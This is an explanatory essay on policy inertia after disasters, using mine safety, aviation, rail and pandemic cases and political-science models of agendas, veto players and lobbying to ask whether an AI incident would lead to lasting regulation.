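# Why governments may not act after a first disaster: policy inertia, gun law and AI incidents

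## What a first disaster is expected to change

Many safety laws date from the years just after a disaster. American coal mining is the usual example. In 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 miners, and in 1910 Congress created a federal Bureau of Mines. Congress passed a Coal Mine Health and Safety Act in 1969, a year after 78 miners died at Farmington, also in West Virginia. It passed a broader Mine Act in 1977, after 26 deaths in Letcher County, Kentucky. History News Network's *Why Miners Are Cynical About the Prospects for Reform* includes the miners' saying "Safety laws are written with the blood of miners," which has a more general version, that regulation is written in blood.

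People who worry about a dangerous technology and see governments doing little about it often predict that a first serious accident will make governments regulate when arguments have not persuaded them. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell, a computer scientist, recalled the head of one AI company telling him privately that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate". Others doubt this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which uses game theory to model the race to build advanced AI, predicts that a limited disaster would barely slow the race unless it also changed what the competitors stood to gain or lose.

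Coal mining also gives reason for doubt. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, the worst American mine disaster in 40 years. The latest law listed in the *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, kept by the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), is from 2006.

### Four terms

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, smaller than the feared catastrophe, that could persuade people the larger danger is real. In May 1990 the centre wing fuel tank of a Philippine Airlines Boeing 737 exploded. Six years later the same kind of tank exploded on TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 that had just left New York, and all 230 people aboard died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, listed the Philippine explosion as one of the precedents in its *TWA 800 Overview*.

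The "could" in that definition matters because writers on AI have often counted an event as a warning shot only if it succeeds in raising concern. The online discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* defines a warning shot as an event that makes a large share of the relevant people more worried. A topic page on the EA Forum, a site for debate about doing good effectively, defines it as a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) by raising concern. Under either definition, an event that everyone ignores cannot be a warning shot, so it makes no sense to ask whether warning shots work. The research group AI Impacts has noted that people use "warning shot" and related terms inconsistently.

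A preventive measure is a rule, institution or expenditure meant to make a later or larger harm less likely, as opposed to relief or punishment afterwards. As a preventive measure, the 1969 coal law required federal inspectors to visit every underground mine four times a year, according to MSHA's *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*. The law also provided relief by compensating miners who already had black lung, a disease caused by coal dust.

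Policy inertia is the tendency of policy to stay in place even when the problem, the evidence or public opinion has changed. In April 2025, fifteen years after the Upper Big Branch mine disaster, two members of Congress from Virginia announced that they would reintroduce a bill to strengthen the Mine Safety and Health Administration's powers over repeat violators, according to Safety+Health's *Lawmakers say forthcoming bill will help 'prevent future mine tragedies'*. As *Policy Competition and Friction* points out, one obvious source of inertia is that the people who enacted a policy are usually still in power.

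Lasting regulation is a binding rule that a government enacts and carries out, and that is still substantially in force about ten years later. The 1977 Mine Act qualifies because it still governs MSHA's work. The first federal safety standards for coal mines, from 1947, do not qualify because Congress provided no means of enforcing them and they expired after one year.

### Seven steps from event to lasting rule

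The expectation that a disaster will produce lasting regulation is really a series of expectations, each of which has to come true:

1. An event happens, early enough for a rule to prevent something worse.
2. Investigators, officials and the public attribute it to the right cause.
3. It draws attention, as what political scientists call a focusing event.
4. Somebody has a preventive proposal that lawmakers or regulators can take up.
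5. They enact it.
6. Officials carry it out: they hire inspectors, write the detailed standards and penalise violators.
7. The rule survives later governments, lawsuits and reviews.

Newspapers cover the fifth step but seldom the sixth. In 2006, while Congress was preparing a new mine safety law, the federal government employed 200 fewer mine inspectors than five years earlier, although new mines were opening, according to History News Network. Several official reports on Upper Big Branch faulted MSHA for failing to use powers it already had, according to KTOO's *Mine Safety Reform Stalled Three Years After Deadly Blast* (2013).

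Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all seven succeed is then about 21 per cent. If the event has already happened, six steps remain and the chance rises only to 26 per cent. For an even chance of completing all seven, each step would need to succeed about 91 per cent of the time. One unlikely step can lower the overall chance as much as a moderate risk of failure at every step, since six steps at 95 per cent and one at 29 per cent also give about 21 per cent. Nobody has measured the true rates. The example shows only that the whole sequence can be more likely to fail than to succeed even when each step is likely to succeed.

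The steps are not independent, however, and this can change the answer a great deal. Suppose each step succeeds in 80 out of 100 disasters. The whole chain succeeds 80 per cent of the time if those are the same 80 disasters at every step, and never if at least one step fails in every disaster. The 21 per cent figure holds if the steps are independent, or if each 80 per cent is already the chance of success given that every earlier step has succeeded.

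There is good reason to think that successes cluster. According to West Virginia Public Broadcasting, Americans watched the Farmington disaster unfold on national television, Congressman Ken Hechler then paid to bring hundreds of miners and the victims' widows to protest at the Capitol, and doctors who treated black lung testified before Congress. A movement like that helps at several steps, because it holds attention, presses for a particular law and complains when inspectors fail to turn up. If four disasters in five had such a movement and a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, while the fifth had no movement and a 20 per cent chance, the average for each step would still be 80 per cent, but the whole chain would succeed in about 56 per cent of cases.

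Opponents also make the failures cluster. According to e-WV, the online encyclopedia of West Virginia, coal operators lobbied effectively against one mine safety bill after another before 1969. Success at the third step can also undermine the second, because great alarm makes politicians act before investigators know what went wrong.

The chain is also less rigid than the multiplication suggests. Sponsors can reintroduce a failed bill. If every step could be tried twice, with an 80 per cent chance each time, each would succeed 96 per cent of the time and the whole chain about 75 per cent, although whatever blocked the first attempt will often block the second. Not every step is strictly necessary, either. Investigators never determined what caused the Farmington explosion, according to MSHA's *Mine Disaster*, yet the explosion led to the strongest mine safety law the country had seen. The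 cause needs to be known only as precisely as the remedy requires, and regular inspections and fines make sense whatever set off a particular explosion.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay, gives a different list of eight conditions for AI. One of them has no counterpart among the seven steps, which is that the event must turn people against further development of the technology. It might instead persuade them to buy more of it for their own defence.

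### Four kinds of failure

When no lasting regulation follows a disaster, critics tend to say that the government failed to act. That phrase covers at least four outcomes, in which the process leading from disaster to lasting regulation fails at different stages.

Congress barely responded to the Upper Big Branch mine explosion. Regulators had been unable to close dozens of mines with thousands of violations, HuffPost (2010) reported, and lawmakers in both parties vowed that such a tragedy would never recur. Congressman George Miller's mine safety bill was defeated that December. Mine operators could keep working while they appealed against citations, and the backlog of appeals grew from 16,000 at the time of the explosion to more than 19,000 a year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Families of dead miners feel let down by Washington* (2011). "The sad thing is that nothing will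 happen until the next major disaster," Miller said. The newspaper did find some improvements, so "no response" describes Congress better than it describes the government as a whole.

A symbolic response shows concern but leaves the industry's obligations much as they were. The Bureau of Mines, created in 1910, is a fair example. Its staff could study mines and investigate accidents, but federal inspectors had no right to enter a coal mine until 1941. *Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and 't Hart, 2019) reviews the work of the political scientist Murray Edelman, who argued that reassuring political language works as a palliative. It can be hard to tell at the time whether a response will only reassure people or lead to stronger rules. After an explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 miners in 1951, President Truman reluctantly signed a mine safety law while denouncing its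 shortcomings. The law exempted mines with fewer than 15 employees and set no fines for breaking a safety standard. Still, it looks weak rather than merely symbolic, because it gave inspectors the power to order miners out of a mine in imminent danger, and later Congresses built on it.

The first response to the crash of TWA 800 addressed the wrong cause. Eight days after the crash, when many people believed a bomb had brought the aircraft down, the White House set up a commission on aviation safety and security under Vice-President Al Gore. Almost all of its recommendations took effect for international flights, according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB eventually concluded that fuel vapour in the centre tank had exploded. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, issued its final rule on that danger twelve years after the crash, Defense Daily reported. The security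 measures may well have been worth having for other reasons, but they did not make the fuel tanks any safer.

Governments also undo their responses to disasters. In July 2013 a runaway train carrying crude oil derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. In May 2015 the US Department of Transportation ordered railways to fit electronically controlled brakes, which apply on every car at almost the same moment, to certain trains of 70 or more tank cars of flammable liquid. Vantuono's *USDOT repeals ECP brake rule* gives the first deadline as January 2021, with a limit of 30 miles an hour for trains that missed it. In 2018 PHMSA, the department's office for hazardous cargo, withdrew the requirement as "not economically justified" in *Removal of Electronically Controlled Pneumatic Brake System Requirements*. Safety experts objected that the change left the public exposed,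 according to The Regulatory Review's *Putting the Brakes on Crude Oil Train Regulation*. If the department's calculations were right, though, the repeal corrected a mistake and is hard to call a failure.

### Considered refusal

A government may also consider a preventive measure and reject it because it would not work or would cost too much. The best-documented case is the proposal to require safety seats for infants on aircraft. American airlines let children under two fly free on an adult's lap, and in several crashes infants held this way died who would have survived in a safety seat. In 1995 the NTSB asked the FAA to require the seats, and the Gore commission considered the issue in 1997. In August 2005 the FAA announced that it would not require them.

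The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) gives the agency's full reasoning. Safety seats would have prevented three infant deaths in 32 years of airline accidents, none of them after 1994. A rule requiring them would make parents buy another ticket, raising fares for an average party with an infant by 45 per cent, and some families would drive instead. The agency assumed that a third would do so on trips under 500 miles, 5 per cent on trips of 1,000 to 1,500 miles, and none on longer trips. Over ten years, this would add 11.3 million family trips and 6.4 billion vehicle miles to the roads. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, the rule would cause about 72 road deaths and might save one infant in the air. Even if the estimate were five times too high, about 14 people would die for each infant saved.

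Paediatricians at two American universities reached a similar view using a more cautious assumption. The rule would probably cause more deaths than it prevented if only 5 to 10 per cent of families drove instead of flying, according to UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents* (2003); the FAA's assumption works out at 14 per cent. The NTSB had objected in 1995 that the FAA's projections relied on incomplete information. In its *Disposition of Safety Recommendation A-95-51* (2004), it again classed the FAA's answer as unacceptable, after its staff had presented their own analysis of how many families would drive. Both agencies wanted fewer deaths but disagreed about that number, which evidence could in principle settle.

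McConnell and 't Hart define policy inaction as not intervening when other plausible interventions were available. They distinguish calculated inaction, where officials decide that the costs outweigh the benefits or that they should wait, from inaction caused by ideology, powerful opponents, inattention or a lack of means. They accept that doing nothing can be good policy, but warn that the motive is often open to dispute. A minister blocked by an industry, for example, would rather say that the government considered the measure and decided against it. The FAA's refusal is credible largely because the agency named the measure, published its figures and left them open to challenge by another agency.

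Calling inaction a failure therefore assumes that the measure would have prevented enough harm to outweigh its cost and any new harm it caused. A disaster is much stronger evidence that a danger is real than that a given remedy would reduce it at an acceptable cost. The FAA had 32 years of accidents to count. When the feared catastrophe has never happened, no such record exists, and a government has to rely on estimates whether it adopts a preventive measure or refuses it.

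## How disasters gain and lose political attention

A plane crash that kills 200 people gets more attention than 200 separate car accidents. *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement, 2015) takes this comparison from the political scientist John Kingdon. It fits the case of the infant seats that the FAA declined to require. The 72 road deaths that the agency expected would have happened one family at a time over ten years, with nothing to connect them to a rule about aircraft. Political attention follows the amount of harm only loosely, and much of the research on disasters and policy tries to work out what else it depends on.

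### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of American health and transport policy, is still the usual starting point. It is about the agenda, the short list of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time. Kingdon built on the 1972 "garbage can" model, in which people carry pet problems and solutions around an organisation until a decision brings them together. In a passage that University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces, he says that people come up with solutions out of self-interest, for instance to keep a job or enlarge a unit, and not in response to a particular problem.

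Kingdon described three "streams" of activity that run largely independently of one another.

In the problem stream, many conditions compete to be treated as problems. Officials hear about them through statistics, complaints about existing programmes, and crises. Statistics and complaints often fail to get a reaction, and Kingdon thought that problems usually "need a little push" (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*).

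In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government propose, criticise and recombine remedies. Kingdon called this the "policy primeval soup". Proposals survive if they look workable and other specialists gradually get used to them, which can take years.

The politics stream includes the national mood as politicians perceive it, the positions of interest groups, and which party holds power. A change of government often gives policymakers the motive and the opportunity to act.

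Cairney and Jones (2016) explain in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* that policy changes much only when three streams (problems, policies and politics) come together during a brief policy window. Policy entrepreneurs try to join the streams. They put time and money into a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave" because they can use an opportunity but can't create one.

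The streams move at different speeds. Attention can shift in a day, while a workable proposal takes years, so for a disaster to bring regulation, someone has to have the proposal ready beforehand. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) say that many windows open but most close before anyone can use them.

New aviation security rules came remarkably fast after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they drew mostly on proposals that already existed. Warnement cites research by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, who found that debates after the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 and the loss of TWA 800 had left many of these ideas "on the shelf". The security measures that followed TWA 800 were aimed at the wrong cause, but the arguments over them helped with the response to the 2001 attacks five years later. A response that looks like a failure after one disaster may therefore have some value after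 the next.

### Why attention fades

Twelve years before Kingdon's book, the economist Anthony Downs had described what happens to public interest once a problem has been discovered. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that most American domestic "crises" reflect a regular cycle of public interest and boredom more than any change in real conditions. He called it the issue-attention cycle and gave it five stages:

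1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are often worse at this stage than when the public finally notices.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events alarm people, who also believe that the country can solve the problem fairly quickly.
3. **Realising the cost of significant progress.** People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and also sacrifices by large groups who benefit from the present arrangements.
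4. **Gradual decline of intense interest.** Some people become discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering the second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes that the government set up during the peak usually carry on.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to have three features: they hurt a minority much more than everyone else, they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. American coal mining in 2010 fits well. Few people worked underground, while many used electricity from coal. An explosion could hold the country's attention for a time, but the backlog of safety appeals that built up afterwards was not exciting enough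 to keep it.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) notes that Downs left the timing of the third stage unclear. If people realise the cost before a law passes, it may never pass. If they realise it afterwards, the government already has an agency with staff, a budget and clients, and these do not disappear when the public loses interest.

Peters and Hogwood then looked for the cycle in 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between March 1933 and mid-1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak in activity. The 1940s accounted for 61 per cent of the changes in defence, and the 1970s for 67 per cent of those in environmental policy. The peaks came during the height of public concern or just after it. Activity then declined, but it stayed on average 66 per cent above its pre-peak level in the areas where they could compare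 the two periods.

That average hides large differences between policy areas. Welfare went from about nine changes a decade before its peak to 25 afterwards, while transport went only from about 20 to 22. The final "decade" in the data also lasts twelve and a half years, and Peters and Hogwood concede that a reorganisation may just rearrange the organisation chart. Their evidence shows that government activity often outlasts public excitement, but not whether the agencies did anything useful.

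Public support can also outlast the excitement. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polling on the environment, Downs's own example. People had largely stopped naming pollution among the biggest problems, but their support for environmental protection had lasted. People may go on wanting a rule long after they have stopped thinking about it, although politicians then have less to fear from voters.

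### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" but used it loosely. It covered a disaster, a powerful symbol, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, needed something he could count, and set five conditions:

- **The event is sudden.** Officials and companies get little or no time to prepare for it.
- **It is relatively rare.** Road deaths happen every day, so one more seldom makes news.
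- **It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm.** Actual deaths are not essential.
- **The harm is, or could be, concentrated** in a definable place or "community of interest", such as the people in one occupation.
- **Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.** Nobody in government has a head start in deciding how to describe it.

Birkland called anything that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will attract. Using this definition, a researcher can record deaths, damage and the number of people affected, and then see whether the agenda changed.

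Birkland compared the news coverage and congressional hearings that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. The size of the disasters alone did not explain the differences. Earthquakes had an organised community of seismologists and engineers, who used the attention to argue for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes, though a more familiar danger, had no comparable community pressing for prevention, and Congress talked mainly about relief. Warnement points out that earthquake remedies are so technical that ordinary people rarely mobilise around them, a situation the political scientist Peter May called "policies without publics". A small group of specialists with a proposal seems to have mattered more than widespread public worry.

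Oil spills and nuclear accidents complicate that conclusion. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and public anger at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted, had less concrete results. Birkland attributes this to the accident's intangible effects and to nuclear politics already being highly polarised. Many organised groups were active on nuclear power, but they wanted opposing policies.

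With only four types of disaster to compare, however, it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the damage and how much from the politics. The oil spill left oiled beaches and dead seabirds, while the reactor accident left almost nothing to photograph.

### Events that fit badly

Some important events meet only part of Birkland's definition.

| Condition | COVID-19, as judged by DeLeo and colleagues | Near miss | Event made public months later |
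|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | No | Usually | The disclosure is sudden |
| Relatively rare | Yes | Often not | Varies |
| Harmful or revealing future harm | Yes | Yes, by revealing it | Yes |
| Concentrated | No, global | Usually | Varies |
| Officials and public learn together | No, officials knew first | Only if someone publicises it | No |

DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland himself, concluded that the COVID-19 pandemic did not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, although many commentators called it one. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and the United States confirmed its first case on 20 January 2020. Americans therefore had weeks of warning, which nobody gets before an earthquake. Federal health agencies began responding in the first week of January, but most of the American press did not cover the virus heavily until February and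 March.

The COVID-19 pandemic took over the agenda in Congress and the press. DeLeo and colleagues counted entries in the *Congressional Record* and stories in the *New York Times* about COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, and avian and swine influenza in each quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70 per cent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 per cent more stories in the *Times*.

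These percentages are rough because they rest on nine months of the pandemic and because the study reads its coefficients directly as percentages. In this type of model, a coefficient of 0.7 would normally mean a doubling, not a 70 per cent rise. On either reading, a few cases of a frightening new disease could evidently draw much more attention from Congress. For avian influenza, a rise of one standard deviation, only about eight cases, went with 32 per cent more entries in the *Record*.

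Between March and August 2020, Congress enacted eleven laws in response to the pandemic, including a $2 trillion relief package. According to DeLeo and colleagues, none changed existing policies or institutions to prevent a similar crisis. Instead, they paid for urgently needed tests, care, wages and loans. In the earlier case of avian influenza, cases accumulated slowly over several years, and policymakers used the time to revise emergency organisation and the liability rules for vaccines. A slow threat can give a government time to prepare that a sudden one does not, which casts doubt on the idea that only a shock prompts governments to act.

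A near miss can meet the harm criterion in Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which includes events that merely reveal a danger. Three Mile Island was close to being a near miss, and it became famous because everyone heard about it at once. Most near misses get little publicity. If an operator closes a stuck valve in time, the plant files a maintenance report and Congress holds no hearing. A near miss can therefore focus attention only if it is publicized, and the people best placed to publicize it are often those it would embarrass.

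An event that becomes public months later fails the last condition. In November 2017 the taxi-hailing company Uber revealed that hackers had taken data on 57 million people about a year earlier. The news of the theft, and of the company's silence about it, was still sudden, so it seems best to treat the disclosure as the potential focusing event. Delay still matters, because it gives the people responsible time to prepare their account and may turn an argument about security into one about honesty.

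### Who says what went wrong

After any disaster, somebody has to define the problem it exemplifies, and people who want new rules usually try to define it broadly. After the Farmington mine explosion, campaigners made black lung part of the case for the 1969 law, although the disease has nothing to do with explosions. In Kingdon's view, slow, scattered harms usually need a push to get attention, and campaigners used the explosion to give black lung that push.

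People content with existing rules usually try to keep the issue small. They can describe the accident as a freak event or the work of one careless employee. DeLeo and colleagues note that if people accept a disaster as unforeseeable, they blame chance rather than human failings. Opponents of change can also deliberately widen the debate. On very divisive subjects, including school shootings, each side may flood the discussion with its own version of the problem and its own remedies, leaving less room for the other's. More attention can then make agreement harder.

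The political scientist Deborah Stone treats such explanations as causal stories. In a passage that Warnement quotes, she describes conflicts over them as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". Each story suggests its own remedy, such as better airport screening if a bomb destroyed TWA 800, or different aircraft fuel tanks if fuel vapour did.

Stone goes too far when she says that causal theories in politics are neither right nor wrong, since investigators eventually established that the bomb theory was wrong. But her point holds for blame, because agreeing on a physical cause does not settle who should have prevented it. A fuel vapour explosion may be the fault of the manufacturer who designed the tank or the regulator who approved it, or it may be a danger that nobody could have foreseen. The Philippine Airlines explosion of 1990 made it much harder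 to claim in 1996 that the danger was unforeseeable. An ignored incident can still be useful after the next disaster, as evidence that somebody had been warned.

### From attention to enactment

These theories explain why an issue gets attention better than why a law passes. Kingdon's framework is mainly about how issues reach the agenda, and Downs wrote mostly about the public. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a further step, in which one idea has to prevail over competing ideas and become formal policy. DeLeo and colleagues add that even a new law does not prove that anyone has learned from the disaster, since many such laws only increase funding for existing programmes. They also cite research suggesting that policy windows seldom open because of a single event, but result from accumulated experience of several.

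It can also be hard to recognise a policy window until it has closed. If analysts call a period a window because a law passed during it, then every law passed during a window and the theory can never be wrong. Cairney and Zahariadis avoid this by allowing for windows that nobody used, but analysts then need a way to identify an unused window, and the absence of a new law isn't enough evidence of one.

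Writers disagree about what must happen before a policy window opens. In *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, the window opens once the conditions in all three streams are met. Warnement says that two streams may be enough. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, the window opens first, which makes it possible to join the streams. Whether a window is open the week after a disaster would therefore depend on which account is used.

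Cairney and Jones think many studies use Kingdon's theory superficially because it is intuitively appealing and a newcomer can produce a publishable case study after reading one book, or a couple of its chapters. They examined 41 applications that a leading specialist had picked as good examples, and found that few engaged seriously with wider theory and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's concepts. Research on focusing events has a similar weakness. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on such events, calls the concept underdeveloped.

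Defenders of the framework accept much of this. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report that scholars have responded with shared hypotheses and more systematic tests, and have extended the framework to decisions, implementation and the ending of policies. They found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later chapters on the framework, but only 334 were described in their abstracts as applying it. That supports the complaint about superficial use, although it also means that researchers have tried to do more in several hundred studies.

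Researchers can better answer the charge of hindsight by using the definition of a potential focusing event. They can select events by features that were visible at the time, include those that had no effect, and only then look at what governments did. The COVID-19 study used this method, and its events included the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s, which had no detectable effect on Congress or the *Times*. The method can show which disasters tend to get attention, but DeLeo and colleagues regard what lawmakers do with that attention as "ultimately a political question". What lawmakers do depends heavily on who has the power to stop them.

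## Why institutions and organised interests hold policy in place

A veto point is a person, body or voting rule that a proposal has to get past before it can change the law. American federal law has several. A bill needs majorities in the House and the Senate and then the president's signature, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. In Greece, a vote of parliament is enough. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, proposed comparing governments by their capacity to change policy instead of sorting them, as earlier writers had, into presidential and parliamentary or two-party and multi-party systems. He calls the people and bodies who must agree "veto players". Policy is harder to change when there are more of them, when their views are further apart, and when each is more united internally. Internal unity matters because a divided chamber can form a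 majority in many different ways, so more bills have a chance of passing.

Counting veto players can mislead, because a player whose views lie between those of two others adds no obstacle. One of those two would already block anything the middle player opposed. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gives the example of French presidents, who add no obstacle when they belong to the parliamentary majority. But when President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the government had to take the same measures through parliament as ordinary bills.

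Removing vetoes can speed up lawmaking even without a disaster. The Single European Act of 1987 let European governments decide by weighted majority many questions on which custom had required unanimity. Hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years.

### The decisive member

In the US Senate, a minority can use a filibuster to keep a bill from coming to a vote. Ending one takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can block most bills. In 2013, for example, 54 senators voted for wider background checks on gun buyers, but the proposal failed.

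Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), argues that the decisive vote is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, since a bare majority is often not enough to pass a law. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, sets out the model as a sequence. The member in the middle of the chamber proposes a bill, the member whose vote would end a filibuster decides whether it can proceed, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress may override the veto. "Gridlock" in this model means that major bills keep failing even though majorities in Congress, or the president, seem to prefer them to existing law.

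*Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (Krehbiel, 1996) predicts gridlock even when one party holds both the presidency and Congress, although people often blame it on divided government. The political scientist David Mayhew had already found that Congress passed about as many important laws under divided government as under unified government. Tsebelis attributes Mayhew's finding to the filibuster. Since 1979, the majority party has very rarely held the 60 Senate seats needed to end one, so an important bill usually needs votes from both parties whoever is president.

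### A chamber of 100 members

Suppose a chamber of 100 members is deciding only how strict a safety law should be. The members are numbered from 1 to 100, and each member's number is the level of strictness he or she prefers. Each votes for whichever option is closer to that number. The current law's strictness is 42, and changing it takes 60 votes.

Members 43 to 100 want a stricter law, which makes 58 votes. To reach 60, the sponsors also need members 42 and 41, but member 41 already finds the law slightly too strict and votes against any tightening. If 51 votes were enough, the decisive member would be number 50, who would accept anything above 42 and below 58.

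Now suppose a disaster makes every member want a law 5 points stricter. Member 41 now prefers a law at 46. The current law is 4 points too weak for her, so she accepts any new law less than 4 points too strict, which means anything below 50. The sponsors propose 49 and win with exactly 60 votes.

Then opinion returns to its original level. Loosening the law also takes 60 votes, but only members 1 to 48 want a weaker law. Its opponents would need everyone up to member 60, who thinks 49 is already too weak. The same rule that blocked reform before the disaster now keeps the reform in place. Opinion would have to fall more than 11 points below its original level before the chamber could loosen the law.

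Small changes to the example make a large difference to what the chamber can do just after the disaster:

| Law before the disaster | Rise in everyone's preferred strictness | Votes needed | Possible tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 point | 60 | None |
| 42 | 5 points | 60 | To anything below 50 |
| 42 | 8 points | 60 | To anything below 56 |
| 55 | 5 points | 60 | None |
| 42 | 5 points | 67, to override a veto | None |

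In the fourth row, the disaster is as alarming as in the second, but the law was already moderate. Magazinnik notes that the further the existing law is from what most members want, the further it can move. In the last row, the decisive member is number 34, and a hostile president raises the alarm needed for any tightening from just over 1 point to just over 8.

The protection covers only the text of statutes. The US Department of Transportation could withdraw its requirement for electronic brakes on oil trains without the votes of 60 senators, and Congress can cut funding for a safety law's inspectors without changing the law.

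The model also predicts some laws that legislatures never pass. If the law stood at 10, member 41 would accept any tighter law below 72, so the chamber could tighten it at once without a disaster. Yet American coal mines operated for decades before federal inspectors could enter them. A voting threshold explains why a moderate law stays in place, but not why a dangerous industry goes almost unregulated when most lawmakers would prefer stricter rules. Magazinnik lists the absence of parties and interest groups among the model's assumptions.

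### Organised interests

An organised interest is a group or firm with the members, money or votes to press its view on lawmakers over many years. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some interests organise and others don't. Everyone who shares an interest gains from a successful campaign, whether or not they helped pay for it. Members of a large group are therefore tempted to leave the work to others, but in a small group with a lot at stake, one member may gain enough to make paying for the whole campaign worthwhile.

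Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $10 million each and would be worth $2 each to 100 million people. In total, it would cost $100 million and bring $200 million in benefits. Each company has good reason to spend a million dollars on lobbyists to stop the rule, but few citizens would give up an afternoon to support it for the sake of $2. Preventive rules are even harder to pass because the people whose lives they will save do not know who they are.

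Olson explained the existence of many large groups by the private benefits they offer members, such as insurance or professional journals. People join for these benefits, and the group can then spend part of their fees on politics. But conviction matters more than he allowed, since many people pay to support environmental campaigns that would continue without their money.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished four types of politics in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), based on whom a policy burdens and whom it benefits.

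| Type | Who pays | Who benefits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Almost everyone | Almost everyone | State pensions |
| Interest-group | One small group | Another small group | Mine safety, with operators against miners |
| Client | Almost everyone | A small group | A subsidy for one industry |
| Entrepreneurial | A small group | Almost everyone | Car safety, clean air |

Mine safety is thus an easier case for reformers than it looks, because the beneficiaries worked together, had a union and could march on the Capitol. Most rules against rare disasters belong in the last row, where Olson's argument suggests that the industry should nearly always win.

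Wilson thought that a skilled entrepreneur could sometimes beat an organised interest by rousing an inattentive public, often with the help of a scandal or crisis. Around 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year when Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. Private detectives hired by General Motors followed him and questioned his acquaintances, and in March 1966 the company's president apologised before a Senate subcommittee. Federal car safety laws followed that September. No particular crash prompted these laws, and thousands of separate deaths had not brought Nader the attention he got from General Motors' blunder.

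Such victories are fragile, because reporters and volunteers move on while the industry keeps dealing with the new agency every week. Organised interests on opposing sides can also produce a standstill. *Revolving Gridlock*, a study of Congress by David Brady and Craig Volden, describes a bill late in Ronald Reagan's presidency to raise the minimum wage. Legislators facing elections did not want to upset either the unions or the main business associations. Neither chamber held a vote on final passage, and conservative senators filibustered until the Democratic leaders gave up for the year.

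A lobby can block most bills in the US Senate by persuading 41 senators, even if it doesn't persuade the public. Veto points like this make lobbying easier for those who want to keep the existing law. Before a disaster, that is usually the industry, and afterwards it may be safety campaigners.

### Policy drift

The minimum wage also shows how a group can gain when Congress does not act. The federal rate reached $7.25 an hour in July 2009, in the last step of an increase that Congress had passed in 2007. Fifteen years later it had not changed, and inflation had reduced its value by nearly a third, so employers who wanted a lower minimum wage got one in real terms without a vote in Congress.

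In a 2004 article on the American welfare state, the political scientist Jacob Hacker described policy drift, in which a policy's wording stays the same but its effect changes because the world around it changes. He was mainly concerned that workers and families faced new economic risks that older social programmes did not cover. He saw drift as more than neglect, because opponents of those programmes could block updates even when they had no chance of repealing them.

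Safety rules drift when an industry grows or changes its methods, because the danger can increase even if nobody weakens a rule. American railways carried fewer than 10,000 carloads of crude oil in 2008 and more than 400,000 in 2013, the year of the Lac-Mégantic disaster, while federal standards for the tank cars stayed much the same. A new technology may have no specific law to begin with, so opponents of regulation only need bills to stall, as most AI bills in Congress have.

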